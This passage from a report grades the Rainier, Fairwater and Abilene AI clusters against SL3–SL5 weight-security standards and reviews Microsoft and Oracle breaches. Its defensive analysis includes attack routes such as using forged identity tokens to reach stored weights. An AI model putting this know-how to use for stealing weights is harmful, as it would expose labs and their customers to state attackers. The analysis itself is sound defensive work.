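Ontiveros and colleagues call the individual buildings "unremarkable". They judge the blueprint, which Amazon optimized for air cooling, identical to the one AWS used for its cloud data centers five years earlier. The design therefore dates from around 2020, four years before RAND published its security levels.

DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that work started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. Building that fast is much easier from a standard plan than from a new one with shielded walls.

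None of this is direct evidence about the interior. Satellite images can show a building's layout and cooling equipment, but not a double-door entry chamber or a layer of metal in a wall. Amazon may have changed details that outside analysts can't see.

The cooling is the best reason to doubt that these halls have the shielding SL5 needs. Amazon cools them with outside air and uses no cooling water from October to March. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 57 megawatts of computing in each of the first seven buildings. If the air warms by 15 degrees Celsius as it passes through, each building needs roughly 3,000 cubic meters of air per second, more than an Olympic swimming pool holds. That air must enter and leave through openings, and the SL5 draft requires every opening to preserve the secure barrier. Metal honeycomb vents can let air through while blocking radio signals, but a builder would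 normally plan such a large area of them from the start.

The published design therefore contradicts SL5's construction rules, although this conclusion relies heavily on one firm's comparison of blueprints. SL4's building requirements are much looser. A hall with no other customers, no windows near the machines and solid outer walls could meet them, so the construction is plausible for SL4.

### Amazon's best case

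Amazon's main advantage is that it designs the chips, servers, network and buildings itself. It can order a source-code audit or better protection of the data inside a processor from its own engineers, whereas most operators would have to ask a chip maker. Anthropic can ask for these too, because it is heavily involved in all design decisions for Trainium, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Fewer requirements are therefore "beyond the operator" at Rainier than at a cluster of Nvidia chips.

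Amazon's experience also counts in its favor, since few companies have had as much practice running machines that hold other people's secrets. AWS rents computers to the public, including some people who would attack other customers, and has spent two decades keeping customers isolated from one another.

That practice mainly concerns attacks by one customer on another or on Amazon. SL4 and SL5 must also protect the tenant from a spy among the operator's staff. An engineer with legitimate access to the control plane is already past the barriers that stop a hostile customer.

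Putting one company in charge of everything also makes it harder to build independent layers of defense. If Amazon's engineers write the chip firmware, the network software and the access controls, one recruited insider or compromised build system might affect all three. Thiergart and colleagues also want diverse suppliers for critical components where feasible, so Amazon might have to buy some equipment from other companies even where its own was better.

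Amazon designs its own chips but relies on outside companies to make them and many of the other parts. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection. Amazon's designs plausibly meet SL5's rule on hardware sources, but neither Amazon nor Anthropic has shown that the parts and factories behind those designs meet it too.

The "one company" argument has also become a little weaker. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon moved Annapurna, its chip group, out of AWS in December 2025 and plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Until now, customers could only rent these chips in Amazon's buildings. Once they are on sale, a foreign intelligence service could buy some through a front company and take them apart in its own laboratory. Honest buyers could examine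 them too, so more flaws may be found and fixed.

### Technicians, builders and visitors

By June 2026, Amazon had reported nearly 1,000 hires at New Carlisle, according to Inside INdiana Business' *AWS graduates first New Carlisle workforce cohort, reports nearly 1,000 hires*. Many of them may never enter a server hall, and SL5 would distinguish sharply between them and those who do.

Under the draft standard, only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the secure area without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. People in this tier fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and investigators interview them and their references. The employer screens them again every 13 months. Everyone else, including a vendor's repair technician, needs an escort from the highest tier for the whole visit.

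Inspecting each of the original 31,000 servers for ten minutes a week would take another 260 people working in pairs. The campus's computing power has since more than doubled. Amazon could hire enough people, but finding and vetting hundreds for the highest tier would be slow.

Construction creates another risk because, if Amazon keeps to the expected schedule, builders will be working on the same campus as data halls already in operation until early 2028. A fence, separate gates and guards can keep the builders away from those halls, and Amazon may well have all of these.

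In June 2026, AWS let journalists onto the campus for the first time, according to ABC57's *AWS opens doors to $11 billion data center campus*. The draft's rules allow escorted visitors in secure areas but not cameras or microphones, so a press visit does not by itself break them. Guards, entry logs and a ban on personal devices are plausible at New Carlisle, but the operator may need government help with vetting that could detect a foreign agent.

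### What Amazon could still add

| Measure | Verdict today | Adding it to finished halls |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and rooms for one lab (SL3, SL4) | Plausible | Probably already in place |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data (SL4) | Plausible for training, contradicted for serving customers | Possible where cables leave the protected area |
| Air gap (SL5) | Contradicted for halls that serve customers | Possible for halls that only train |
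| Separate control plane | Plausible | Possible, but Amazon loses the convenience of shared tools |
| Enclave in one facility (SL5 draft) | Contradicted if training spans distant sites | Possible, with smaller training runs |
| SCIF-type walls and shielding (SL5) | Contradicted | Only by emptying the hall and rebuilding much of it |
| Hardware made in-house or by vetted suppliers (SL5) | Plausible for the designs | Only by replacing the chips |
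| Guards, entry logs and device bans (SL4) | Plausible | Possible within months |
| Vetting that can detect foreign agents (SL5) | Partly beyond the operator | Possible in part, but slow |

Most of the SL4 measures in the table involve staff, software and cabling, so Amazon could add them without tearing anything down. The shielding for SL5 is expensive and harder to add. Thiergart and colleagues warn that organizations cannot retrofit such features at short notice. Workers would have to seal every joint, pipe and air duct, which they could hardly do around running servers.

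Closing a hall to shield it would be expensive even without counting the work itself. Epoch AI's cost estimate comes to about $2.2 billion per building, which appears to include the chips. Spread over five years, that is $1.2 million for each day a building is idle. Amazon could shield individual racks instead, but these machines depend on a strong flow of outside air, so each enclosure would need its own way to let the heat out.

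It would be cheaper to use the finished halls to serve Claude's customers and build secure ones for training. The 14 planned buildings are the obvious candidates, since Epoch AI expects them to hold slightly more than half of the campus's computing power. This would protect only unreleased models, but those are a prime target for states.

Time is short even for the new buildings. By mid-2026 their site had reached the foundation stage at most, and the first 16 buildings took 22 months to go from a similar stage to operation. To be running by the end of 2029, the last year of the SL5 Task Force's target, a new building would need its foundations by about the beginning of 2028, and its plans would already have to include the shielding.

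Amazon plans to spend another $15 billion on 2.4 gigawatts of data centers in northern Indiana, using the same infrastructure as Rainier. In November 2026 it broke ground on a 304-acre campus in the region, as Inside INdiana Business reported in *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus*. Neither project is necessarily for Anthropic, but if Amazon repeats the present design, each new campus will have the same retrofit problem.

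Amazon can replace the chips without replacing the walls, but before manufacturing starts, engineers have to include features such as memory that the host server cannot read and encrypted links between chips. In Haranas (2026), *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, Amazon's cloud chief Matt Garman expects the first Trainium4 UltraServers in production in the second half of 2027, so it is probably too late for major changes to that chip. If Trainium4 lacks a feature that SL5 needs, Anthropic will have to wait for a later generation, which it has the option to buy under its agreement with Amazon.

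## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and its record against state hackers

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of data centers that it designed to train and run AI models. By mid-2026 two were operating, one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and one in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. Several identical sites were under construction elsewhere in the United States, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter*.

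Amazon says little about the links between its sites, but Microsoft advertises Fairwater as a network that can train one model across several US states at once. State hackers linked to China and to Russia have broken into Microsoft's corporate systems, and a US government board investigated one of the cases in detail. That record helps in judging whether a government that gets into an operator's systems could go on to reach a lab's cluster.

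### Who uses the sites

Each site runs one large cluster of Nvidia Blackwell processors. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates 636 megawatts of computing power in four buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) estimates 369 megawatts in the one building running there so far, and projects that the campus will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Nothing public shows that Microsoft has reserved either site for OpenAI. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence Team and Copilot (its AI assistant) among the users of the joined network, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Microsoft the likely users of both sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company wants to assign jobs flexibly across the sites to keep the processors busy. That would be harder if one customer had a whole site. Fairwater looks like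 a shared system in which OpenAI may have some machines to itself.

Microsoft could still meet SL3's rule against sharing machines by giving each server to one customer at a time. But a hidden change to the firmware can survive when a server passes from one customer to the next, a risk that a permanently reserved cluster avoids. The operator therefore has to clean and check every machine before the next customer's weights arrive. Microsoft's posts about Fairwater don't describe how it does this.

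Microsoft also competes with its tenant, OpenAI, by developing its own MAI models. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that its Maia 200 chips were running both OpenAI's models and its own. Microsoft also uses OpenAI's models in Copilot, so copies of OpenAI's weights probably exist well beyond the Fairwater sites.

Epoch AI reports that QTS, a data center developer, built the Atlanta site and leases it to Microsoft. OpenAI's weights may therefore be on machines that Microsoft runs in another company's building. Two more buildings are going up on the campus, and Epoch AI does not know whether they are for Microsoft. If they aren't, another customer's staff will be working next door.

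### One training system in two states

Microsoft's AI WAN (wide-area network) connects the Fairwater sites to each other and to older AI supercomputers through optical cables reserved for AI traffic. The sites also connect to the rest of Azure, a network of more than 400 data centers. The Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*.

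It is unclear whether any training run on Amazon's clusters spans several states, but Microsoft intends a network of sites to support a single job, according to its general manager Alistair Speirs. This conflicts with the SL5 draft's single-facility rule for weight enclaves.

It is less clear how much OpenAI has used the link. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that it had connected the two sites, but it did not bring the Wisconsin equipment online until April. The early announcements therefore described what the network could do. Microsoft has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both sites.

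Such training would far exceed SL4's suggested cap on outgoing data. If two sites trained a model with a trillion weights and exchanged a full two-terabyte set of updates once a minute, the link would have to carry about 267 gigabits per second, around ten million times the cap. Even if the updates were compressed a hundredfold, the traffic would still be about 100,000 times the cap.

Moving jobs between sites exposes the weights more directly. A lab that pauses a training run in Georgia and resumes it in Wisconsin has to send the weights themselves along the cable. The network is fast enough to make this routine. Inside a site, the connection between two processors runs at 800 gigabits per second, enough to carry two terabytes in 20 seconds.

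The draft's rule on hardened, alarmed conduits is also a problem. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of fiber for the AI network, some of it new and some bought years ago and repurposed. The company seems unlikely to install alarms along even the 700 miles between the two sites, let alone the rest.

Encryption is much easier to add. Azure's policy is generally to encrypt traffic between its data centers, so the AI WAN plausibly has at least one layer. The draft's two encryption devices would both have to keep up with the training traffic. A state could also record encrypted traffic now and wait for a quantum computer that can break it. The wait would protect a lab somewhat, because old weights lose value, but a recording made in 2026 would still reveal how the lab built its models once decrypted. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) acknowledges this threat and sets a goal of moving critical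 products and services to quantum-resistant encryption by 2029.

Microsoft would give up less than Amazon by complying with the single-facility rule, because its buildings are much larger. Its Wisconsin building has more than six times the estimated power of an early Amazon building in New Carlisle. A lab that kept its training run inside the Wisconsin building would have a little over a third of the two Fairwater sites' combined computing power. That would still be a serious sacrifice for Microsoft, whose Azure technology chief, Mark Russinovich, says training now needs more than two data centers' worth of equipment.

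### The other requirements

| Measure | Verdict for Fairwater | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for one lab at a time (SL3) | Plausible | Microsoft can assign whole servers, but several organizations use the network |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data (SL4) | Contradicted while sites train together | Updates need far more bandwidth |
| Air gap (SL5) | Contradicted | The sites connect to the rest of Azure |
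| Separate control plane | Plausible | Microsoft has not described one, and stresses integration with Azure |
| Enclave in one facility (SL5 draft) | Contradicted while sites train together | One job can span several states |
| SCIF-type walls and shielding (SL5) | Plausible | No published feature rules them out or confirms them |
| Hardware made in-house or by vetted suppliers (SL5) | Beyond the operator for the processors | Nvidia designs them |
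| Guards, entry logs and device bans (SL4) | Plausible | In Atlanta, they may depend partly on the landlord |
| Vetting that can detect foreign agents (SL5) | Partly beyond the operator | It may need government help |

Fairwater is easier to shield than Rainier because liquid cools its processors. If the coolant warms by 15 degrees Celsius, removing the Wisconsin building's heat takes about six cubic meters of water per second, compared with about 20,000 cubic meters of air. Builders can shield openings for pipes far more easily than openings for that much air, and they could enclose individual racks without cutting off the cooling. Microsoft has never said that it shielded the pipe openings or enclosed the racks.

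Microsoft does worse on hardware. It can't audit the source code of Nvidia's processors without Nvidia's cooperation, and it uses commodity network switches to avoid depending on one supplier, which keeps costs down but gives it more companies to vet. The switches run Microsoft's own operating system, SONiC, though, so its engineers can audit that software. Microsoft also designs security chips that protect encryption keys in its servers.

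Microsoft's staffing is similar in scale to Amazon's. Nearly 10,000 construction workers helped build the first Wisconsin facility, and nearly 550 people worked there full time when Microsoft (2026) declared it fully operational in June. Construction of a second facility next to it will continue until 2028, and Microsoft would have to keep those builders away from the running machines. Its past use of China-based engineers to support US government cloud systems is a reason to ask about remote staff as well.

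### The stolen signing key of 2023

An intruder may not need to enter any of these buildings. When a person or program signs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token with Microsoft's digital signature. Other services check the signature before letting the holder in. Organizations use an identity system called Entra ID, and consumers use a separate, older one. Anyone who steals a key used to sign these tokens can forge them in other people's names.

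That happened in 2023, but Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had already entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Microsoft believes the group first compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft then bought. Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials without noticing the intruders. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that Microsoft thinks the group was looking for documents about identity and about how Microsoft manages Azure. The second topic is as worrying for a lab as the first, because Azure's management systems start and configure customers' machines.

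By May 2023 the group had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but ran into delays. Its staff replaced these keys by hand, and they stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the procedure was linked to a major outage. Staff received no alert that an old key was still valid.

The key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but the software that checked tokens for some applications, including email, did not distinguish consumer keys from business keys. This let the group open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. The group broke into the mail of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

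The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023, with the help of a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the key had leaked and had confirmed none of them when the board finished its review. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that the key was in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It had found no such dump, and it took six months to correct the post.

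The board, which the US government set up to review major cyber incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud companies already had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack, so the attackers' skill is unlikely to be the only reason the intrusion succeeded.

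The group is known to have used the key only to read email. Microsoft found no sign of intrusion into the identity system, and the board did not report any access to customers' servers. But the security company Wiz concluded that the key could sign tokens for many other types of application. The board also considered it unresolved whether the group had taken other keys.

### Midnight Blizzard and the Entra ID flaw

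In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion by a different group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard and which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft said the group guessed the password of an old test account, used that account to reach the corporate network, and read senior staff's email. Nearly two months later, Microsoft said the group had also reached source code and internal systems.

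Microsoft said at the time that it had no evidence of a breach of the systems that host customers' services. The stolen material could still help someone attack a cluster. Some of the emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, and a state that has an operator's source code can search it for flaws without time pressure. AI models have since made that search much easier.

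The closest thing to a demonstration of the route is a flaw in Entra ID that the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema disclosed in September 2025. It could have given an attacker administrator rights in nearly any organization that used Entra ID. Microsoft's services used an undocumented type of token to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which organization the token came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and found no sign that anyone had abused it.

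This did not require a stolen signing key. The possible damage went beyond email, because an administrator with such rights can also take control of an organization's Azure resources. For a lab that rents machines on Azure, those resources could include the cluster and the stored weights.

### From a stolen identity to the weights

No model weights are known to have been stolen in these cases. To steal them, an intruder with a forged or stolen identity would still need the cluster to accept that identity, the ability to open the files, and enough bandwidth to copy them.

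Whether the cluster would accept it depends on how much infrastructure Fairwater shares with the rest of Azure. In an older interview with The Next Platform, Microsoft's Nidhi Chappell said that Bing and ChatGPT ran on Azure's public infrastructure, and that Microsoft deliberately used the same infrastructure for its own teams and outside customers. The interview probably predates Fairwater, so it is weak evidence about the current arrangement. But Microsoft's description of the Wisconsin site mentions Azure Blob Storage, its ordinary storage service, which can accept Entra ID tokens. If a training run's snapshots are stored there, an intruder who could read them could steal the model's weights without access to the processors.

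Encryption doesn't necessarily stop an attacker with a forged identity. Cloud storage normally decrypts a file automatically for anyone with a valid token, because the encryption is meant to protect against stolen disks. Encryption stops the attacker only if the lab keeps its own key and the system that releases the key doesn't rely on Microsoft's tokens. Otherwise, the storage and the key vault count as a single layer under RAND's rule, even if each has several protections.

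Copying model weights should be much easier to notice than copying the State Department's emails, because the weights are far larger. If the average email took up 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 stolen emails came to about six gigabytes, and a two-terabyte weights file is more than 300 times that size. But the email theft went on for weeks before anyone noticed, and the State Department, Microsoft's customer, raised the alarm. A lab therefore has good reason to insist on receiving its operator's access logs and to monitor them itself.

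State hackers who got inside Microsoft's identity system could therefore plausibly reach a lab's cluster, but nobody has shown that they could. Microsoft could largely settle the question by disclosing whether Fairwater's administrators sign in through a separate identity system with its own signing keys.

### Microsoft's repairs

Microsoft responded to its critics with the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security program launched after the 2023 theft. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. Microsoft had listed 29 objectives in November 2025. If the list hasn't changed since, eleven are in none of those groups.

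The table compares the board's main criticisms with what Microsoft has reported since. The entries on signing keys draw partly on TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* and on an April 2025 update from Microsoft.

| Criticism | What Microsoft has reported | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand, then stopped | Hardware modules store the keys and rotate them automatically; the consumer signing service runs on confidential virtual machines | Largely |
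| A consumer key opened business mailboxes | Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2023; by November 2025 one standard library checked over 94% of its Entra ID tokens | Mostly |
| Microsoft failed to detect forged tokens | "High coverage" for critical tokens, without a figure; more than 350 detections of suspicious behavior, including over 100 recent ones | Partly |
| Microsoft lacked the logs to trace the theft | Two-year retention policy; 72% of services used the standard log format in November 2025 | Partly |
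| An infected laptop joined the corporate network | Access to production systems requires locked-down devices | Mostly |
| Microsoft was slow to correct its public account | Faster customer notices; it publishes cloud flaws even when customers need not act | Partly |
| Midnight Blizzard got in months after Storm-0558 | 1.4 million unused apps removed; a program to cut excessive app privileges was 78% complete in November 2025 | Partly |

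The work on keys is the most convincing because it fixes specific failures that the board identified. An old key should no longer stay valid for years because nobody replaced it. But Microsoft improved its key storage without establishing how thieves got the 2016 key, so it can't be sure that it closed the route they used.

Token checking is a weaker point. Mollema's discovery came two years after the Storm-0558 theft, and in both cases software accepted a token it should have rejected. The standard library is a sensible response, since it gives engineers one piece of code to get right. The next such flaw is most likely to be in the old interfaces that don't use it.

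Many of the other figures are percentages close to 100, but even a small gap can be enough for a state attacker. Phishing-resistant sign-in covers 99.97 percent of Microsoft's pairs of users and devices. If there were half a million such pairs, 150 would lack this protection, and Storm-0558 needed only one engineer's device in 2021. Progress has also slowed on the measure that matters most for clusters, which is protection against credentials stolen in one part of the company being used in another. The unprotected share fell from about 6 percent in April 2025 to 2 percent in November and 1.3 percent by July 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether the remaining 1.3 percent includes credentials for managing AI clusters.

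The board will not check the repairs, because the US government dismissed its members in January 2025. The published figures come from Microsoft and cover the whole company, with no breakdown for Fairwater. They are good evidence that Microsoft has become harder to break into, but SL4 is based on the assumption that state hackers will sometimes get in anyway, so meeting it also depends on what stops them once they are inside.

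OpenAI could provide part of the protection itself by keeping the keys to its stored weights outside Azure and releasing them only to machines that pass attestation. Someone with a forged Microsoft token would then get only encrypted files. The processors would still have to protect the weights once they are decrypted, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips do only in part.

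## Oracle's cluster for OpenAI at Abilene, Texas

OpenAI also trains models on a campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs the machines. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. The campus has therefore held the weights of a model for which OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking ability, which makes the campus an obvious target for a state.

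The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of power for computing, or 824 megawatts in all. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two were running by 1 November 2026. But Oracle had delivered six buildings by September and still called the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, according to Dina's *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (2026). Each building holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), so a full campus holds about 400,000. Their electricity comes from the grid and a gas plant on the site.

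Lancium, an energy infrastructure company, owns the campus, and OpenAI leases from Oracle rather than from the builder, an AI infrastructure company called Crusoe, according to Futuriom's *Crusoe* (2025). Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, with money from funds managed by Blue Owl and from Primary Digital Infrastructure. The same companies sponsored the other six, according to Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advised Crusoe. A single hyperscaler leases the entire campus, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025). The hyperscaler is Oracle, which owns the chips OpenAI uses and runs them as part of its cloud.

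Crusoe is building a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next door, on land where OpenAI and Oracle had planned to expand (Crusoe, 2026). Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that its two buildings will open in late 2027, so construction crews will be working beside OpenAI's halls until then.

### What a longer chain does to security controls

OpenAI has the most to lose at Abilene, but it rents from Oracle, not from Crusoe. If OpenAI wants a rule for Crusoe's electricians, it probably has to ask Oracle to put the rule in Oracle's lease with Crusoe. The leases are not public, so the two examples below follow common practice in leased data centers and may differ from the arrangements at Abilene.

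The first is about who may enter the hall. Suppose a cooling pipe starts to leak at night. The person who can fix it probably works for Crusoe or a subcontractor. The SL5 draft requires an escort from the highest vetting tier for the whole visit, so Oracle must either keep such escorts on site day and night or accept Crusoe's. Crusoe's badge system may control the outer door and Oracle's the hall, in which case each company holds only part of the record of the visit. OpenAI sees neither log unless its contract gives it that right. SL4 also requires further approval before even two people can reach the machines, but this rule is weaker if Oracle's approver accepts Crusoe's report of a leak without checking it.

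More people handle a server after it fails. OpenAI's software detects the fault and moves the work elsewhere, and an Oracle technician pulls the server from the rack. It may go back to the company that assembled it, or to Nvidia, while a replacement comes from a warehouse. Memory loses its contents without power, but a drive inside the server could hold a snapshot of the weights. If OpenAI encrypted the drive and kept the key, a thief gets nothing useful. If it didn't, Oracle has to destroy the drive on site and prove that it did. Someone also has to check the replacement's firmware before OpenAI gives it a key.

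These repairs would be routine. With four processors in each server, a full campus has about 100,000 servers. If 5 percent failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, and each replacement would need the same care as the first. Magouyrk has said Oracle now also lets customers bring their own hardware. A lab that did so could choose its suppliers and keep its failed parts, but Oracle owns the chips at Abilene.

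The chain of companies has one advantage for meeting SL4, which calls for four independent layers of security. These layers are hard to achieve when one company's engineers build and manage everything. Crusoe's guards and Oracle's administrators work for different employers and probably use different systems, so one recruited insider is less likely to control both. This only helps if each company does its own checks.

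### Bare-metal machines

Oracle's published security design deals mainly with attacks by one customer on another. In many clouds, each server runs a hypervisor, the operator's software for dividing a machine among customers. The hypervisor often enforces the network rules too, so a customer who breaks into it may be able to reach other customers' machines. Oracle moved network control to separate hardware that the server's operating system cannot change.

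Oracle also rents out bare-metal servers, on which it installs no hypervisor or other software of its own. Before a server goes to a new customer, a hardware root of trust reinstalls the firmware, which should remove anything the previous customer left behind.

This means no Oracle program runs on the servers that hold the weights, and Oracle administrators have no accounts on those servers' operating systems. The lab still has to trust the network hardware, because a device attached to a server can sometimes read the server's memory. As at Rainier, the operator also keeps its control plane and physical access to the machines.

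A flaw that the security company Wiz disclosed in 2022 illustrates the control-plane problem. In some cases, an Oracle cloud customer who knew the identifier of another customer's storage volume could attach that volume to their own machine and read it. Oracle fixed the flaw within a day of Wiz's report. Bare-metal servers would not have prevented this, because the missing permission check was in the cloud's storage service.

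As the tenant, OpenAI has to secure everything above the firmware. It must choose and patch the operating system, manage its engineers' accounts, set the network rules and decide where to keep encryption keys. It also has to watch for intruders on the servers, because Oracle has no software there to detect them.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described how the company did this work for its earlier supercomputers. Those ran on Microsoft's Azure, and OpenAI's engineers signed in through Entra ID, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI has not said whether it kept Entra ID when it moved work to Texas. If it did, a flaw like the one Mollema found in Entra ID could expose machines that Microsoft doesn't run.

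### Grading the site

| Measure | Verdict for Abilene | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machines and rooms for one lab (SL3, SL4) | Shown for the processors | Oracle has delivered whole buildings to one customer |
| Hardware cap on outgoing data (SL4) | Plausible for training, contradicted for serving customers | Answers to customers would exceed the cap |
| Air gap (SL5) | Contradicted for any halls that serve customers | Oracle has not described a separate network for training |
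| Separate control plane | Plausible | Oracle builds isolated regions for governments, but Abilene runs on its ordinary cloud brand |
| Enclave in one facility (SL5 draft) | Plausible | The campus would have to count as one facility |
| SCIF-type walls and shielding (SL5) | Plausible | No published feature rules them out or confirms them |
| Hardware made in-house or by vetted suppliers (SL5) | Beyond the operator for the processors | Nvidia designs them |
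| Guards, entry logs and device bans (SL4) | Plausible | Crusoe and Oracle probably share the work |
| Vetting that can detect foreign agents (SL5) | Partly beyond the operator | It may need government help, and several employers have to take part |

Abilene is the only one of the three clusters rated "shown" for exclusive use. Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six whole buildings "to the customer", and Epoch AI identifies OpenAI as the user. This evidence covers the processors but not the systems that manage them. Magouyrk also praised Oracle's "large multi-tenant fleet", and the tools that run that fleet may well be used at Abilene too.

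The site also does better than Fairwater on the single-facility rule. Crusoe (2025) describes one network joining all eight buildings, so OpenAI can run a very large training job without sending updates to another state. But if an enclave had to fit in one building, a job inside it would have only an eighth of the campus's computing power.

If OpenAI trains a model entirely at Abilene but serves it from other sites, at least one full copy of the weights has to leave Abilene. Sending that copy over the network would far exceed SL4's suggested cap, so staff would have to carry it out on encrypted disks.

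Abilene uses liquid to cool its processors, as Fairwater does, which makes shielding easier than at Rainier, although the design also allows air cooling. But construction brought about 7,000 workers to the site every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*, and nobody could watch them all closely enough to rule out a hidden device. A public application for an air permit also contains blueprints of the first two buildings. Epoch AI used it for its estimates, and a foreign intelligence service can read it too.

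Staffing would be another obstacle to SL5. Crusoe expected the first two buildings to create almost a hundred local jobs, a figure that may not include Oracle's technicians. Those buildings hold about 25,000 servers, and inspecting each for ten minutes a week would take about 210 people working in pairs.

### The 2025 login-server incident

On 20 March 2025, a person using the name "rose87168" offered six million records for sale on a hacking forum. The seller claimed to have taken them from Oracle Cloud's login servers and said they included encrypted passwords and key files. As proof, the seller pointed to a text file on an Oracle login server that contained the seller's email address.

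Oracle told the news site BleepingComputer that "there has been no breach of Oracle Cloud" and that the published credentials were not for that service. BleepingComputer then showed samples to several companies named in the data, and they confirmed that details such as names and email addresses were genuine.

In early April, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was privately telling some customers that an intruder had stolen old login credentials. Oracle described the affected system as unused for eight years, but one of Bloomberg's sources said some of the credentials dated from 2024. A few days later, Oracle emailed customers that a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers". Oracle said the servers were never part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), that the passwords on them were encrypted or scrambled, and that the hacker had not reached any OCI customer's data.

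Both accounts can be literally true. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Oracle had renamed some older cloud services "Oracle Classic", which let it deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud" when hackers had broken into a different Oracle cloud. Beaumont called this wordplay. A more charitable explanation is that Oracle responded early in its investigation and may have believed the old servers held nothing useful.

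Customers still needed to know whether to change their passwords, and the denial misled them. Oracle took about two and a half weeks to send the email. In mid-April the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organizations that might be affected to reset passwords, though it could not confirm the extent of the intrusion.

The incident is weak evidence about the defenses at Abilene, where Oracle delivered the first racks only in June 2025, but much better evidence about how Oracle discloses break-ins. A lab that relies on its operator to report break-ins should have a contract that defines an incident by what was exposed, such as the lab's weights or its engineers' credentials, rather than by the operator's product names. The contract should also cover the landlord, because Oracle could truthfully say that its cloud was secure even if someone had broken into a badge system that Crusoe runs.

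### OpenAI's demands of May 2024

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists what the company wanted from AI infrastructure. OpenAI published it on 3 May, about four weeks before workers began clearing land at Abilene. It is now a historical document and mentions neither Oracle nor Abilene, but it is the closest thing to a public specification from OpenAI as the tenant.

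OpenAI asked for less isolation than SL5 calls for. It called "airgap" an underspecified term and preferred flexible isolation that lets sensitive systems work offline. It was stricter about insiders, and wanted the weights kept from unauthorized cloud engineers and data center technicians, and from anyone who stole their credentials or recruited them.

| Demand | What Oracle or OpenAI has since shown |
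|---|---|
| Processors that prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until loading | Blackwell chips offer part of this; neither company has said that it is in use at Abilene |
| Isolation from other tenants and from the operator | Exclusive buildings and Oracle's bare-metal design; no public evidence that Oracle's staff cannot reach the weights |
| Physical security, including two-person rules and a ban on carrying data devices in or out | No published details for Abilene |
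| Security audits specific to AI | Oracle has general cloud audits; neither company has published an AI-specific one for Abilene |
| AI for cyber defense | OpenAI said in 2024 that its models analyzed security data; it has not described their use at Abilene |
| Redundant controls and research on how to defeat them | General promises of layered defense; no published test of this site |

OpenAI has kept working on the first demand. It has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its trusted-computing requirements. It is also developing a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom and plans to deploy the first ones by the end of 2026. With its own chip, OpenAI could specify protections that it now has to request from Nvidia. But The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reports talks about putting about 300 megawatts of the chips in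 a data center that OpenAI would lease from SB Energy. If the chips go there, Abilene may not benefit.

The 2024 list also proposed research on remote "kill switches" that could isolate a data center or wipe its data. OpenAI's hardware chief later asked for such switches, along with sensors for abnormal behavior, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. That suggests OpenAI did not yet have them in the form it wanted.

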